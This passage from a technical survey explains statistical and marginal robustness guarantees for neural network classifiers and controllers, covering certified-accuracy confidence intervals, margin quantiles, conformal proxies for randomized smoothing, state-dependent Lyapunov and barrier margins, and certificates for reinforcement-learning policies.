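Proofs over a whole domain have so far worked only for small networks or narrow domains. Certifying every input at run time takes either a specially trained network or a slow certifier. Some researchers therefore accept that a model is fragile on some inputs, as long as they can show that such inputs make up a small share of those it will receive. This weaker, marginal guarantee bounds the failure rate averaged over future inputs but doesn't rule out failure on any particular one.

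### Certified accuracy as an estimate

The simplest such rate is certified accuracy on a test set. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) calls it robust accuracy and treats it as an estimate of the probability that the network is correct and robust at an arbitrary input.

Suppose a verifier certifies 700 of 1,000 randomly drawn test images. The estimate is p = 0.7, with a standard error of

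√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145.

Under a normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 67.2% to 72.8%. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no approximation, gives the wider interval 65.7% to 74.3%. The verifier may have run out of time on some of the other 300 images that are in fact robust, so the true share of correct and robust answers may be higher than either interval.

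Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images, and narrowing it to a tenth of a percentage point on either side would take about 800,000. When failures are very rare, a tight bound takes fewer inputs. If a sample of n inputs contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 30,000 inputs without a failure give a limit of about 1 in 10,000. An image classifier that fails on 30% of its inputs is far above that limit, so the methods below count failures only among answers that the classifier gives with high confidence or that pass a further test.

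### What a single rate hides

Certified accuracy depends on the chosen radius, and so does the ranking of networks. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated the pointwise margin of each correctly classified image for 12 networks that read handwritten digits, using a complete verifier to search over 200 radii in the maximum norm. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the order was reversed, with 49% for the first and 66% for the second.

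An average margin can hide inputs with very small margins. A network with a margin of 0.03 at every input has the same average as one with a margin of 0.001 at half of its inputs and 0.059 at the other half. Sensor noise of 0.01 can change half of the second network's answers but none of the first's. Kielhöfer and colleagues therefore propose reporting a low quantile of the margin distribution, such as the perturbation size that 95% of correctly classified inputs tolerate. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, as in factory quality control, and calculates the corresponding radius from the data.

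Estimating a low quantile takes a fair number of margins. With fewer than 59 inputs, even the smallest margin in the sample is not a 95% lower confidence limit for the 5% quantile, because the chance that all n margins lie above the quantile is 0.95ⁿ, which exceeds 5% when n is below 59. Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 margins in their tests to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust. Computing that many can take a long time, since Bosman and colleagues needed nearly two hours per margin on average, even with two verification queries running in parallel.

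Assuming a shape for the distribution cuts the number of margins needed to about 100. For 11 of the 12 digit networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the margin follows a bell curve. Under such a distribution, no positive radius is safe for every input, but very small margins are rare. If the median margin were 0.04 and the standard deviation of its logarithm were 0.5, then 0.8% of inputs would have a margin below 0.012, and about two in a million would have one below 0.004.

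The second figure is an extrapolation, because about 100 images per network are too few to show whether the curve holds that far into the tail. For most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the margins did not follow a log-normal distribution, so the shortcut is least reliable for networks trained to be robust. They found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, which is some evidence that margins measured on one sample describe another. With only 100 images in each group, though, the test would miss a modest difference.

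### Random neighbours and worst-case neighbours

An early probabilistic definition of robustness comes from Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They considered local robustness too weak, because it covers only the inputs somebody checked, and also too strong, because it forbids failures at neighbours that never occur in practice. Their definition draws two inputs x and x′ at random from the data distribution D and requires

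Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The Lipschitz condition with constant k holds for all but a fraction ε of pairs of nearby inputs. The proposed algorithm for checking this first computes a region guaranteed to contain every violating pair, then samples inside it to estimate how likely a violation is. The algorithm was published without experiments.

The definition is intended for settings without an attacker and is far too weak for settings with one. For example, a classifier's decision boundary might be a flat surface at distance 0.1 from a photograph represented by 3,072 numbers. Only about one in 70 million perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1 crosses that boundary, so random noise will practically never change the classification, but an attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length 0.1.

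Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, take a similar approach. They count an input as robust if at most a chosen share t of the random perturbations around it cause an error, and they estimate the share of robust inputs by sampling. Setting t = 0 gives the worst-case criterion. They consider a small t reasonable because defences such as randomized smoothing can handle the remaining perturbations that cause errors. Without such a defence, an attacker can still use those perturbations.

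### A bound for every confidence level from one sample

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses random sampling only to choose inputs, and considers the worst perturbation at each one. For each sampled input, it records the classifier's confidence and its pointwise margin, which a verifier or an attack measures. For any confidence level κ, it then finds the smallest margin ρ among the sampled inputs with confidence at least κ.

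Suppose the smallest margin among sampled inputs with at least 90% confidence is 0.02. If inputs with that confidence and a smaller margin made up a share ε of all inputs, a large sample would probably have included one. When the confidence threshold κ and the margin ρ are fixed in advance, a sample of ln(1/δ)/ε inputs that includes none of these is enough to rule out a share of ε or more with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 46,000 inputs.

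But here ρ comes from the sample, and the user wants a bound for every κ at once. The sample must therefore include at least one member of every set of the form "confidence at least κ and margin below ρ" that has a probability of ε or more. A sample with this property is called an ε-net. If we plot confidence against margin, each of these sets is a corner region of the plane. The necessary sample size therefore depends only on ε and δ, not on the number of pixels, classes or parameters.

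The resulting theorem also uses p_min, a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence κ or more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is such that, for every ρ and every κ that enough sampled inputs reach, the absence of counterexamples in the sample implies

Pr( margin < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ ) < ε/p_min.

Blohm and colleagues used two settings:

| How they measured margins | ε | p_min | Confidence (1 − δ) | Inputs needed | Bound on the fragile share |
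|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that searches for nearby errors | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% | 989,534 | 1% |
| Bound propagation | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 99% | 31,635 | 5% |

In the first setting, a user can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the inputs at or above a given confidence level have a measured margin below the value looked up for that level. This requires a sample about twenty times as large as for a single pair fixed in advance, but the same sample can be used for every confidence level.

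The bounds in the two rows differ in strength as well as size. The second covers every perturbation up to the stated size, but the first covers only perturbations that this attack can find, because an attack may overstate the margin.

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, far more than any verifier has handled over a whole input domain. In 211 of 230 runs, the bounds agreed with the results on 10,000 unseen test images. If each run had a 1% chance of failing, about two failures would be expected, but there were 19. Many of these came from a few splits of the data, which suggests that the sampled inputs did not match the test images. They had added random noise to a smaller set of images to get enough inputs, instead of collecting new ones.

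A second theorem quantifies the effect of such a mismatch. If the probabilities that the sampled and true distributions give to any event differ by at most Λ, the bound rises from ε/p_min to (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). In the first setting, Λ = 0.001 raises it from 1% to about 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. The bounds for very confident answers loosen most because p_min is small.

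### Replacing the certificate with a calibrated proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues bound a different failure rate, that of a low-compute substitute for a certificate. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over the classifier's outputs on noisy copies of it. In their main experiments, this takes 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 runs with a proxy that adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier on the result, and approves the label if its score is above a threshold λ. The proxy doesn't prove anything about the input, and it makes a false approval when it accepts an input whose label a perturbation has changed.

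A method called conformal risk control sets the threshold. It needs n calibration inputs, a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as λ rises, and a target rate α. It picks the smallest λ for which

(1 + total loss on the calibration inputs)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next input is then at most α, provided that the next input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Under this condition, the next input is no more likely to have a high loss than any calibration input, and the 1 in the formula covers the case where its loss is as large as possible.

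Here the loss at a calibration input is 1 if the proxy approves the input but smoothing fails to certify it, and 0 otherwise. The calibration inputs need no labels, and smoothing has to run only once on each.

The calibration inputs are clean, but an attacker may have changed a future input to make approval more likely. Because the proxy adds Gaussian noise, smoothing theory limits how much a perturbation of size r can raise the chance of approval. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore calibrate to the stricter level Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this level is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the formula allows at most 12 false approvals, since (12 + 1)/(500 + 1) is 2.6%.

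The guarantee is that, whatever perturbation of size up to r the attacker chooses, the probability that a future input has a changed label and still gets approval is at most 5%. The proxy can work alone, or it can pass every input it rejects to the full smoothing certificate as a fallback. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, with a standard convolutional network:

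| Method | Guarantee | Images certified or approved | Approved without support from smoothing | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Pointwise | 70.06% | – | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | Marginal | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | Marginal | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

Used alone, the proxy reduces computation by a factor of 39. It correctly labels and approves 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for smoothing. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network certifies 41.2% at about the same radius in a single run. But the network's certificates are proofs about individual images, so the proxy's higher figure does not make it the better choice where each answer matters.

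The fallback variant saves time but does not certify more images than smoothing. The apparent gain is exactly the 2.29% of images that the proxy approved and smoothing would not have certified. The time saving may be slightly smaller than the table shows. The figure of 829 runs is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images, but if it approves 56.11%, it rejects 43.9%, which would raise the number of runs to about 907.

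The proxy weakens quickly as the radius grows because the calibration level becomes stricter. At a radius of 0.5 it approves 29% of images, against 55% for smoothing, and at 0.75 it approves none. The level at 0.75 is 0.083%, and because of the 1 in the formula, no threshold can meet it with fewer than about 1,200 calibration images. The experiments used 200 to 500. A variant that runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids part of this loss. With a larger network, it approves 39% of images at 0.75, and certifying each new image still takes one run.

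### Where the failures fall

The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, so their share of approved inputs can be higher. If the proxy approves 56% of images, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. In the ImageNet test, smoothing did not support 4.1% of the approvals.

A limit on the average also allows failures to concentrate in one group. If a class makes up 4% of the inputs, the system could fail on every member of it and still meet a 5% limit. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that smoothing did not support about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer, compared with 3.8% for ships. The share of unsupported approvals also varied with the score, from 10–11% just above the threshold λ to 0.1% in the top tenth of scores. Setting a separate threshold for each class would even out the differences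 between classes, but each class would then need its own, larger calibration set.

The guarantee also covers only the worst perturbation of a randomly drawn clean input, so an attacker who can choose the clean input may succeed more often than the average suggests. Someone with 100 photographs would expect about two that the proxy approves without support from smoothing, and could concentrate on those. Repeated attempts also help the attacker, because the proxy draws new noise each time. If it approves a certain manipulated image 10% of the time, an attacker who submits the image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one approval.

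Another limitation is that the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, while a deployed system uses only one. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets from CIFAR-10 and measured the rate of unsupported approvals for each, at radius 0 and a target of 5%:

| Calibration images | Mean rate | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.02% | 2.29 points |
| 500 | 5.00% | 0.93 points |
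| 5,000 | 4.98% | 0.45 points |

The mean rate matches the 5% target in every row, so roughly half of the calibration sets give a higher rate. With 100 images, the excess is often two percentage points or more. Blohm and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it holds with 99% confidence for the sample the user drew. A developer who needs the same assurance from a proxy could aim for a rate below the required one or use a larger calibration set.

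Finally, future clean inputs must resemble the calibration inputs. A new camera or patient group breaks this assumption even without an attack, and the developer must then recalibrate on recent inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as monitoring, auditing large data sets and deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

### Retraining changes the rate

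A measured rate applies only to the trained network it was measured on. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Le and Cao ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

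The digit networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified share at a radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. For the Mars networks, that standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao point out that 11 papers on certified robustness report improvements of at most 9.85 points, all without confidence intervals. The comparison is only suggestive, because Le and Cao's networks had no robustness training and seeds may matter less for networks with such training.

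The choice of radius also makes the digit networks look more different than they are. Their mean certified share falls from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If retraining shifts all of a network's margins by 0.001, its certified share at 0.007 changes by about 30 points, although its typical margin changes by only about 14%. A quantile of the margins would show the smaller difference. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, because images on which it times out count as uncertified.

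Le and Cao then asked whether a network that does well on one set of images also does well on another. They split the 100 images into two halves and compared the share of images certified for each of the ten networks across the halves. For the digits, the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the radius. For the Mars images, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. They conclude that a developer cannot count on a seed that does well on one set of images to do well on new data.

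The small samples may explain much of the weak correlation for the Mars networks. A share measured on 50 images can vary by about 7 points by chance, as much as most of these networks differ from one another. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. The digit networks differ by much more than chance would produce, so their ranking is similar in both halves.

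In both cases, the rate has to be measured again after every retraining. If a developer trains ten networks and keeps the one with the highest certified share, that share is likely to be too high, because the network probably did well on the test images partly by chance. An unbiased estimate and a valid confidence interval require testing the chosen network on new images.

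## The case for controller margins that vary with the state

A failure rate averaged over randomly drawn inputs is hard to apply to a controller, because each action changes the state on which the next action depends. The closed loop may recover from a single bad action but crash after a series of small errors. Engineers therefore ask how large a disturbance or sensor error the loop can tolerate at each state and still progress towards its target.

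A Lyapunov function V measures progress toward the target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The control loop's pointwise margin at a state is the largest disturbance for which V still decreases from there. This margin usually varies between states, and a designer can either use each state's own margin or apply a single worst-case margin to all of them.

### What one state tolerates

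Let x be a system's distance from its target, u the controller's command and w a disturbance. At the next step, the distance is

x⁺ = 1.5x + u + w.

Without control, the distance grows by half at every step. With the controller u = −x, the system becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so the distance halves at every step if there is no disturbance.

Let V(x) = |x|. In the worst case, w pushes the state away from the target and |x⁺| = 0.5|x| + |w|. V then decreases only if |w| is below 0.5|x|, so the margin at x is 0.5|x|. The loop tolerates any disturbance below 1 at x = 2, only those below 0.1 at x = 0.2, and none at the target.

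The uniform margin over a domain that includes the target is therefore zero, yet the controller still keeps the state near the target when the disturbance has a constant bound. Suppose |w| never exceeds 0.3. If the state starts at x = 2, its distance from the target after the first four steps is at most 1.3, 0.95, 0.775 and 0.6875. These bounds approach 0.6, where the margin is exactly 0.3. Closer in, a disturbance can push the state outwards but never past 0.6, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6.

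Sensor errors have their own margin. If the sensor reads x + e, the command becomes −(x + e), and the loop tolerates errors below 0.5|x|, the same margin as for disturbances. With the stronger command u = −2x, the next state is −0.5x + w, and the disturbance margin is still 0.5|x|. But this controller doubles every sensor error, so the sensor-error margin falls to 0.25|x|.

Limits on the command make margins shrink far from the target too. If |u| can't exceed 1, the controller u = −x applies its maximum force whenever |x| is above 1, and the margin there becomes 1 − 0.5|x|. The margin therefore rises from zero at the target to 0.5 at |x| = 1, then falls to zero at |x| = 2. Beyond that point, the state moves away from the target even without a disturbance. Under a disturbance of up to 0.3, the state is guaranteed to move toward the target only when |x| is between 0.6 and 1.4.

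### Why one worst-case margin can be too cautious

Disturbances also vary with the state. Unmodeled air drag grows with speed, for example, and friction in a joint acts only when the joint moves. Suppose the disturbance in the example is at most 0.3|x|, which is at most 0.6 on the domain |x| ≤ 2. A designer who assumes a bound of 0.6 everywhere can prove only that the state settles within 1.2 of the target. With the bound 0.3|x|, the next distance is at most 0.5|x| + 0.3|x| = 0.8|x|, so the state converges to the target.

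A large margin can also leave the controller with no permitted action. This happens with control barrier functions, which many designers use to keep a system inside a safe set. A barrier function h is zero or more at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. For a robot, h could be the distance to the nearest wall. The controller may let h shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so h never becomes negative. Because the model that predicts the next state is imperfect, the controller subtracts a margin c from the prediction and requires

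h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state).

A small robot in the middle of a corridor 1 metre wide is 0.5 metres from the nearest wall and can't get any farther away. With γ = 0.2, the condition requires 0.5 − c ≥ 0.4, so no action satisfies it if the margin c is above 0.1 metres. In the middle of a hall 10 metres wide, the limit on c is 1 metre. If the robot drives fast in the hall and its position error there reaches 0.3 metres, a single margin for both places must be at least 0.3 metres, and the robot can't use the corridor. If it drives slowly in the corridor, with errors below 0.05 metres, a margin of 0.05 metres would be enough there.

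*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a general problem in robust control. The model error is usually unknown and depends on where the system operates. A margin that is too small gives too little protection, and one that is too large makes the controller overcautious or its constraints impossible to meet.

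Differences between states can also shorten proofs. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) verifies a barrier function h by checking sample states and using Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. Suppose h changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the dynamics stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5, and at every sample the next value of h is at least 0.9h + 0.01. At a sample on the edge of the safe set, where h is 0, the next value may be as low as 0.01, so the check covers only states within 0.01/1.5, or about 0.007. At a sample where h is 0.5, the next value is at least 0.46, so the check covers states within about 0.31. The verifier can space its samples about 46 times further apart there and still prove that the system never leaves the safe set.

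### Lyapunov functions for a disturbance that depends on the state

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the state-dependent bound into the training and the proof. Their systems follow

ẋ = f(x, u) + G·d,

where ẋ is the state's rate of change, d is the disturbance and the matrix G determines which parts of the state it affects. The designer supplies a function ε(x) that limits the size of d at each state. One neural network serves as the controller π and another as the Lyapunov function V.

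The disturbance does most harm when it pushes in the direction in which V rises fastest. In that case, V changes at the rate

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V·G‖ · ε(x),

where ∇V is the gradient of V. Wei and colleagues require this rate to be at most −ω(x), where ω is a small positive function, at every state in the region that is at least a distance μ from the target. Rearranging the condition gives

ε(x) ≤ (−∇V·f(x, π(x)) − ω(x)) / ‖∇V·G‖.

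The right-hand side is the pointwise margin at x minus a small allowance for ω. The proof therefore compares the tolerated and expected disturbances at each state and does not require a single value for the whole region.

The inner ball of radius μ is exempt because no loop tolerates a persistent disturbance at the target. Outside the ball V keeps falling, so the state ends up in the smallest level set of V (here, the set of all states where V is below some value) that contains the ball. If the level sets are ellipses twice as long as they are wide and μ is 0.3, the state can still be up to 0.6 from the target.

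The same condition can cover errors in the model. A proven bound on the difference between the model and the true system can serve as ε(x). If the model is exact at the target and its error grows at a limited rate away from it, ε(x) is proportional to the distance from the target. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as strong as this bound, and they leave open how to obtain it.

### Proving the decrease box by box

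Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, so a violation may remain between samples. A separate program then checks three conditions: V is positive away from the target, the inner ball lies inside the certified region, and V decreases fast enough between the two. It uses branch and bound, halving a box of states whenever it can't prove that the relevant quantity is nonnegative throughout the box.

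Both networks consist of layers with bounded Lipschitz constants, so the program can also bound how sharply V curves. Suppose a quantity is 0.1 at the middle of a one-dimensional box that extends 0.2 to either side, and its slope is at most 1 throughout. The slope bound alone gives a lower limit of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the program would have to split the box. If the slope in the middle is only 0.2 and changes by at most 1 per unit, the lower limit is 0.1 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the program doesn't need to split the box.

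Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems. The certified region is the set of starting states from which the state provably stays in the region and approaches the target. The table gives results for their smallest Lyapunov networks, with a standard linear controller for comparison:

| System | State variables | Disturbance bound | Certified share of the state space | Share for the linear controller | Time to verify the decrease |
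|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.1 + 0.1 × angular speed (N m) | 71.9% | 23.3% | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s | 62.1% | 50.6% | 1.9 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.1 | 39.8% | 0.1% | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.02 N of friction | 5.4% | 0.2% | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.003 m/s² of wind | – | – | 8.4 minutes |
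| Robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N | – | – | 9.5 hours |

General-purpose verifiers did much worse on the decrease condition. The solver dReal ran out of time or memory on most of the systems, and α,β-CROWN handled only the pendulum.

Only the pendulum has a disturbance bound whose size varies with the state. Its angular speed can reach 3 radians per second, so a constant bound would have to be 0.4 everywhere, four times the actual bound at rest. With that constant bound and the same controller and Lyapunov function, the proof would fail in a larger region near the target. The experiments show that the method can handle state-dependent bounds, but they don't measure how much these bounds shrink that region.

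The disturbances are also small in the larger systems. The quadrotor's wind, for example, is about a three-thousandth of gravity. Verification time rises steeply with the number of state variables, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become intractable for large systems. The program also reports success once it has narrowed a condition's lowest value to within one millionth, even if that value might be slightly negative. Just outside the quadrotor's inner ball, the required rate of decrease is only about 0.12 millionths, so a run that ended under this rule would not strictly prove that V falls there.

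### Learning the margin while the system runs

Wei and colleagues' method requires knowing ε(x) before deployment. Trakas and colleagues instead estimate a margin from data the controller collects as it operates. They start with the barrier condition above and a cautious margin c_max, then look for smaller margins that are still safe enough.

After each step, the controller computes the barrier loss, which is how far the new value of h falls below the predicted value. If the predicted distance to an obstacle was 1.9 metres and the actual distance is 1.75 metres, the loss is 0.15. If the loss is no larger than the margin c, the true system satisfies the barrier condition despite the model error.

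The designer picks a list of candidate margins below c_max. For each candidate c, the controller tests the hypothesis that c is inadequate, meaning that the loss exceeds c with probability at least α at every step. It keeps a running number E, called an e-value, that measures the evidence against this hypothesis. E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and λ is a chosen gain. The controller certifies c when E reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a false certificate.

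With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a clean step multiplies E by 1.05 and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. For δ = 0.05, E has to reach 20, which takes 62 clean steps with no exceedances. Each exceedance adds about 12 to the number of clean steps needed.

If c is inadequate, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so E doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, E then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the controller checks it. The steps needn't be independent, which matters in a feedback loop because the chosen margin affects the action and the action affects the next loss. All candidates can share the same δ because there is always at least as much evidence for a larger margin as for a smaller one.

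### What the online certificate assumes

A certificate shows only that the risk of exceeding c was below α at some step during the test. The robot may since have moved to a place where its model is less accurate. Trakas and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on how fast the risk can change with the state, with the command and over time. The controller uses a certified margin only if the risk can't have risen above α₀, a level higher than α.

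In the main maze experiment, α is 0.25 and α₀ is 0.30, which leaves room for the risk to rise by 0.05. If the risk could rise by 0.1 per metre and nothing else changed, a certificate would be valid only within half a metre of every position the robot visited during the test. The controller starts new tests at regular intervals so that it has recent certificates to choose from. A margin that varies with the state depends on a rate limit that holds everywhere, as do noise levels that vary with the input in randomized smoothing.

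The method also needs a margin c_max that is valid at every state, meaning that it always leaves some permitted action and the loss never exceeds it. The controller uses c_max whenever no certificate applies, including before the first one arrives. In the narrow corridor, c_max could be at most 0.1 metres, so if the model error in the hall can reach 0.3 metres, no valid c_max exists. The method can therefore make a controller less cautious only if its designers already have a uniform margin.

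Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze 200 times per method. The table compares fixed margins, a method that adjusts the margin to keep the average rate of exceedances on target, and two versions of their own method that differ in how tightly they bound changes in risk:

| Margin | Average size relative to c_max | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk passed α₀ |
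|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% | – |
| Fixed at c_max | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adjusted to an average rate | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, same risk bounds for all candidates | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, bounds adapted to the margin and nearby obstacles | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

The benefit depends on knowing in detail how risk varies. The robot saved no measurable time when every candidate had the same bounds. The adapted bounds made missions 6% shorter, but they relied on knowing the maze's geometry, the maximum disturbance and the distribution of its directions.

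The guarantee concerns the risk at each step, and small risks add up. Trakas and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set at any time, which is δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)ⁿ for n steps after the earliest possible certificate. With the maze settings, δ = 0.20 and α₀ = 0.30, this limit passes 100% at the fifth step. The limit is crude, since breaking the barrier condition once usually leaves the robot inside the safe set. But keeping it below 5% for 1,000 steps with δ = 0.01 would require an α₀ of about 0.00004. Even with the largest allowed gain, the first certificate would then come only after more than 100,000 clean steps.

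### Certifying that a discrete action will not change

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as left, right or stay. Many of these come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A neural network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward expected after taking it, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a controller classifies states, so certification methods for classifiers also apply to it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) applied these methods to each state separately. If the chosen action stays the same for every observation within the allowed error, the sensor error has no effect at that step.

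Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compute a certified radius for each state by randomized smoothing. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and average each action's value. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The smoothed controller keeps its action for every observation within the Euclidean distance

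r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

The radius varies a good deal over a game. In Pong, for example, it rises and falls periodically and is larger when the ball is flying towards the paddle. Wu and colleagues suggest that training could focus on the vulnerable states.

The rescaling is a weak point because it depends on the lowest and highest values the network can produce, which nobody knows. CROP estimates them from sampled states. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with average values of 3 and −3, 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.1. If the values can range from −10 to 10, the radius is 0.007. But if the sampled states suggest a range of −3.5 to 3.5, the calculated radius is 0.086, about twelve times too large. The paper's method avoids the problem by using the share of noisy copies in which each action comes out best, as smoothing does for classifiers, because this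 share always lies between 0 and 1.

Smoothing can also make a controller perform much worse. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed game players earned only 25% to 42% of an ordinary player's reward, even without an attack. Adding a network that removes the noise before the controller sees the observation raised this to between 93% and 99%. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing cut the success rate to about 65% for robots that plan routes around one another. It therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed controller, to which the certificate doesn't apply.

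For continuous commands, such as a steering angle, no certificate can guarantee an unchanged action, because the command normally shifts a little with every change in the observation. Sun and colleagues bound the shift instead. Their controller outputs the median command over noisy copies of the observation. If an attacker changes the observation by at most half of σ, the new median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the commands for noisy copies of the original observation.

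### Why these certificates cannot cover a whole path

A heating controller that switches on below 20 °C and off at 20 °C or above has a margin of |T − 20| at temperature T. A room warming from 19 °C to 21 °C must pass through 20 °C, where the margin is zero. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 °C, no certificate is possible between 19.9 °C and 20.1 °C.

If a controller with discrete actions changes its action as the state changes continuously, its margin must be zero somewhere along the path. The path has to cross a decision boundary, just as a line between two differently labelled images does. More training can't remove the crossing unless the controller stops changing its action along that path.

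A controller that reads its sensor at intervals may get no readings inside the gap. If a room warms from 19.8 °C to 20.2 °C between readings, both readings can have certificates. Every frame of a game can have a positive radius for the same reason. In a deterministic game, a perturbation smaller than the smallest radius along a run changes none of the actions, so the final score stays the same. But a designer can't count on readings missing the gap, since a room that warms slowly will produce some inside it.

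The gap matters less if either action is acceptable. At 20 °C, for example, another minute of heating makes little difference. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore bounds the value of an action instead of requiring the action to stay the same. At each step, its method computes the lowest value each action could have given the sensor error, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If one action's value could be anywhere from 2 to 10 and another's from 5 to 6, it takes the second. This led to fewer collisions in a collision-avoidance task.

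Wu and colleagues extend their certificates to the whole score with a search. At each state whose radius is smaller than the perturbation, the search branches and simulates each action the perturbation could cause. If the game is deterministic, the lowest score among all branches is a guaranteed minimum. Two possible actions at each of three such states give at most eight runs to simulate, but thirty such states could give a billion, so the search is practical only for small perturbations or short games.

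Another approach smooths the whole run at once, by running the controller through many games with noise on every observation and recording how often the score reaches a target. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, trained controllers to have larger per-step radii, which raised the certified average score to up to twice that of earlier methods. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that training a controller to avoid risk generally raises the certified minimum too, particularly for large perturbations.

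These score guarantees cover the moments when the margin is zero, but they weaken as the run gets longer. If a controller reaches its target score in a share p of noisy games, and an attacker can change each of H observations by up to ε, the guaranteed share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ). With p = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed share is 61% for a game of 100 steps and 24% for one of 400, and it falls to zero for a controller that runs indefinitely.

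## The case for one margin over the whole closed loop

Margins that vary with the state are of limited use to an engineer who can't choose which states the system will visit. A disturbance changes the state, the controller acts on the changed state, and a series of small errors can bring the system to a state its designers never tested. The controller still has to act there, since a moving car can't wait while its controller abstains. Many control engineers therefore want an invariant region, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves under any disturbance up to a stated size. The guarantee then has to hold at every state in that region.

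Certifying each measurement as it arrives isn't enough for a closed loop. Wang, Huang and Zhu point out in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) that local certifiers are too slow to run inside most control loops. A proof that a car will avoid a collision for the next three seconds would also have to cover measurements that haven't arrived yet.

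### How small errors add up

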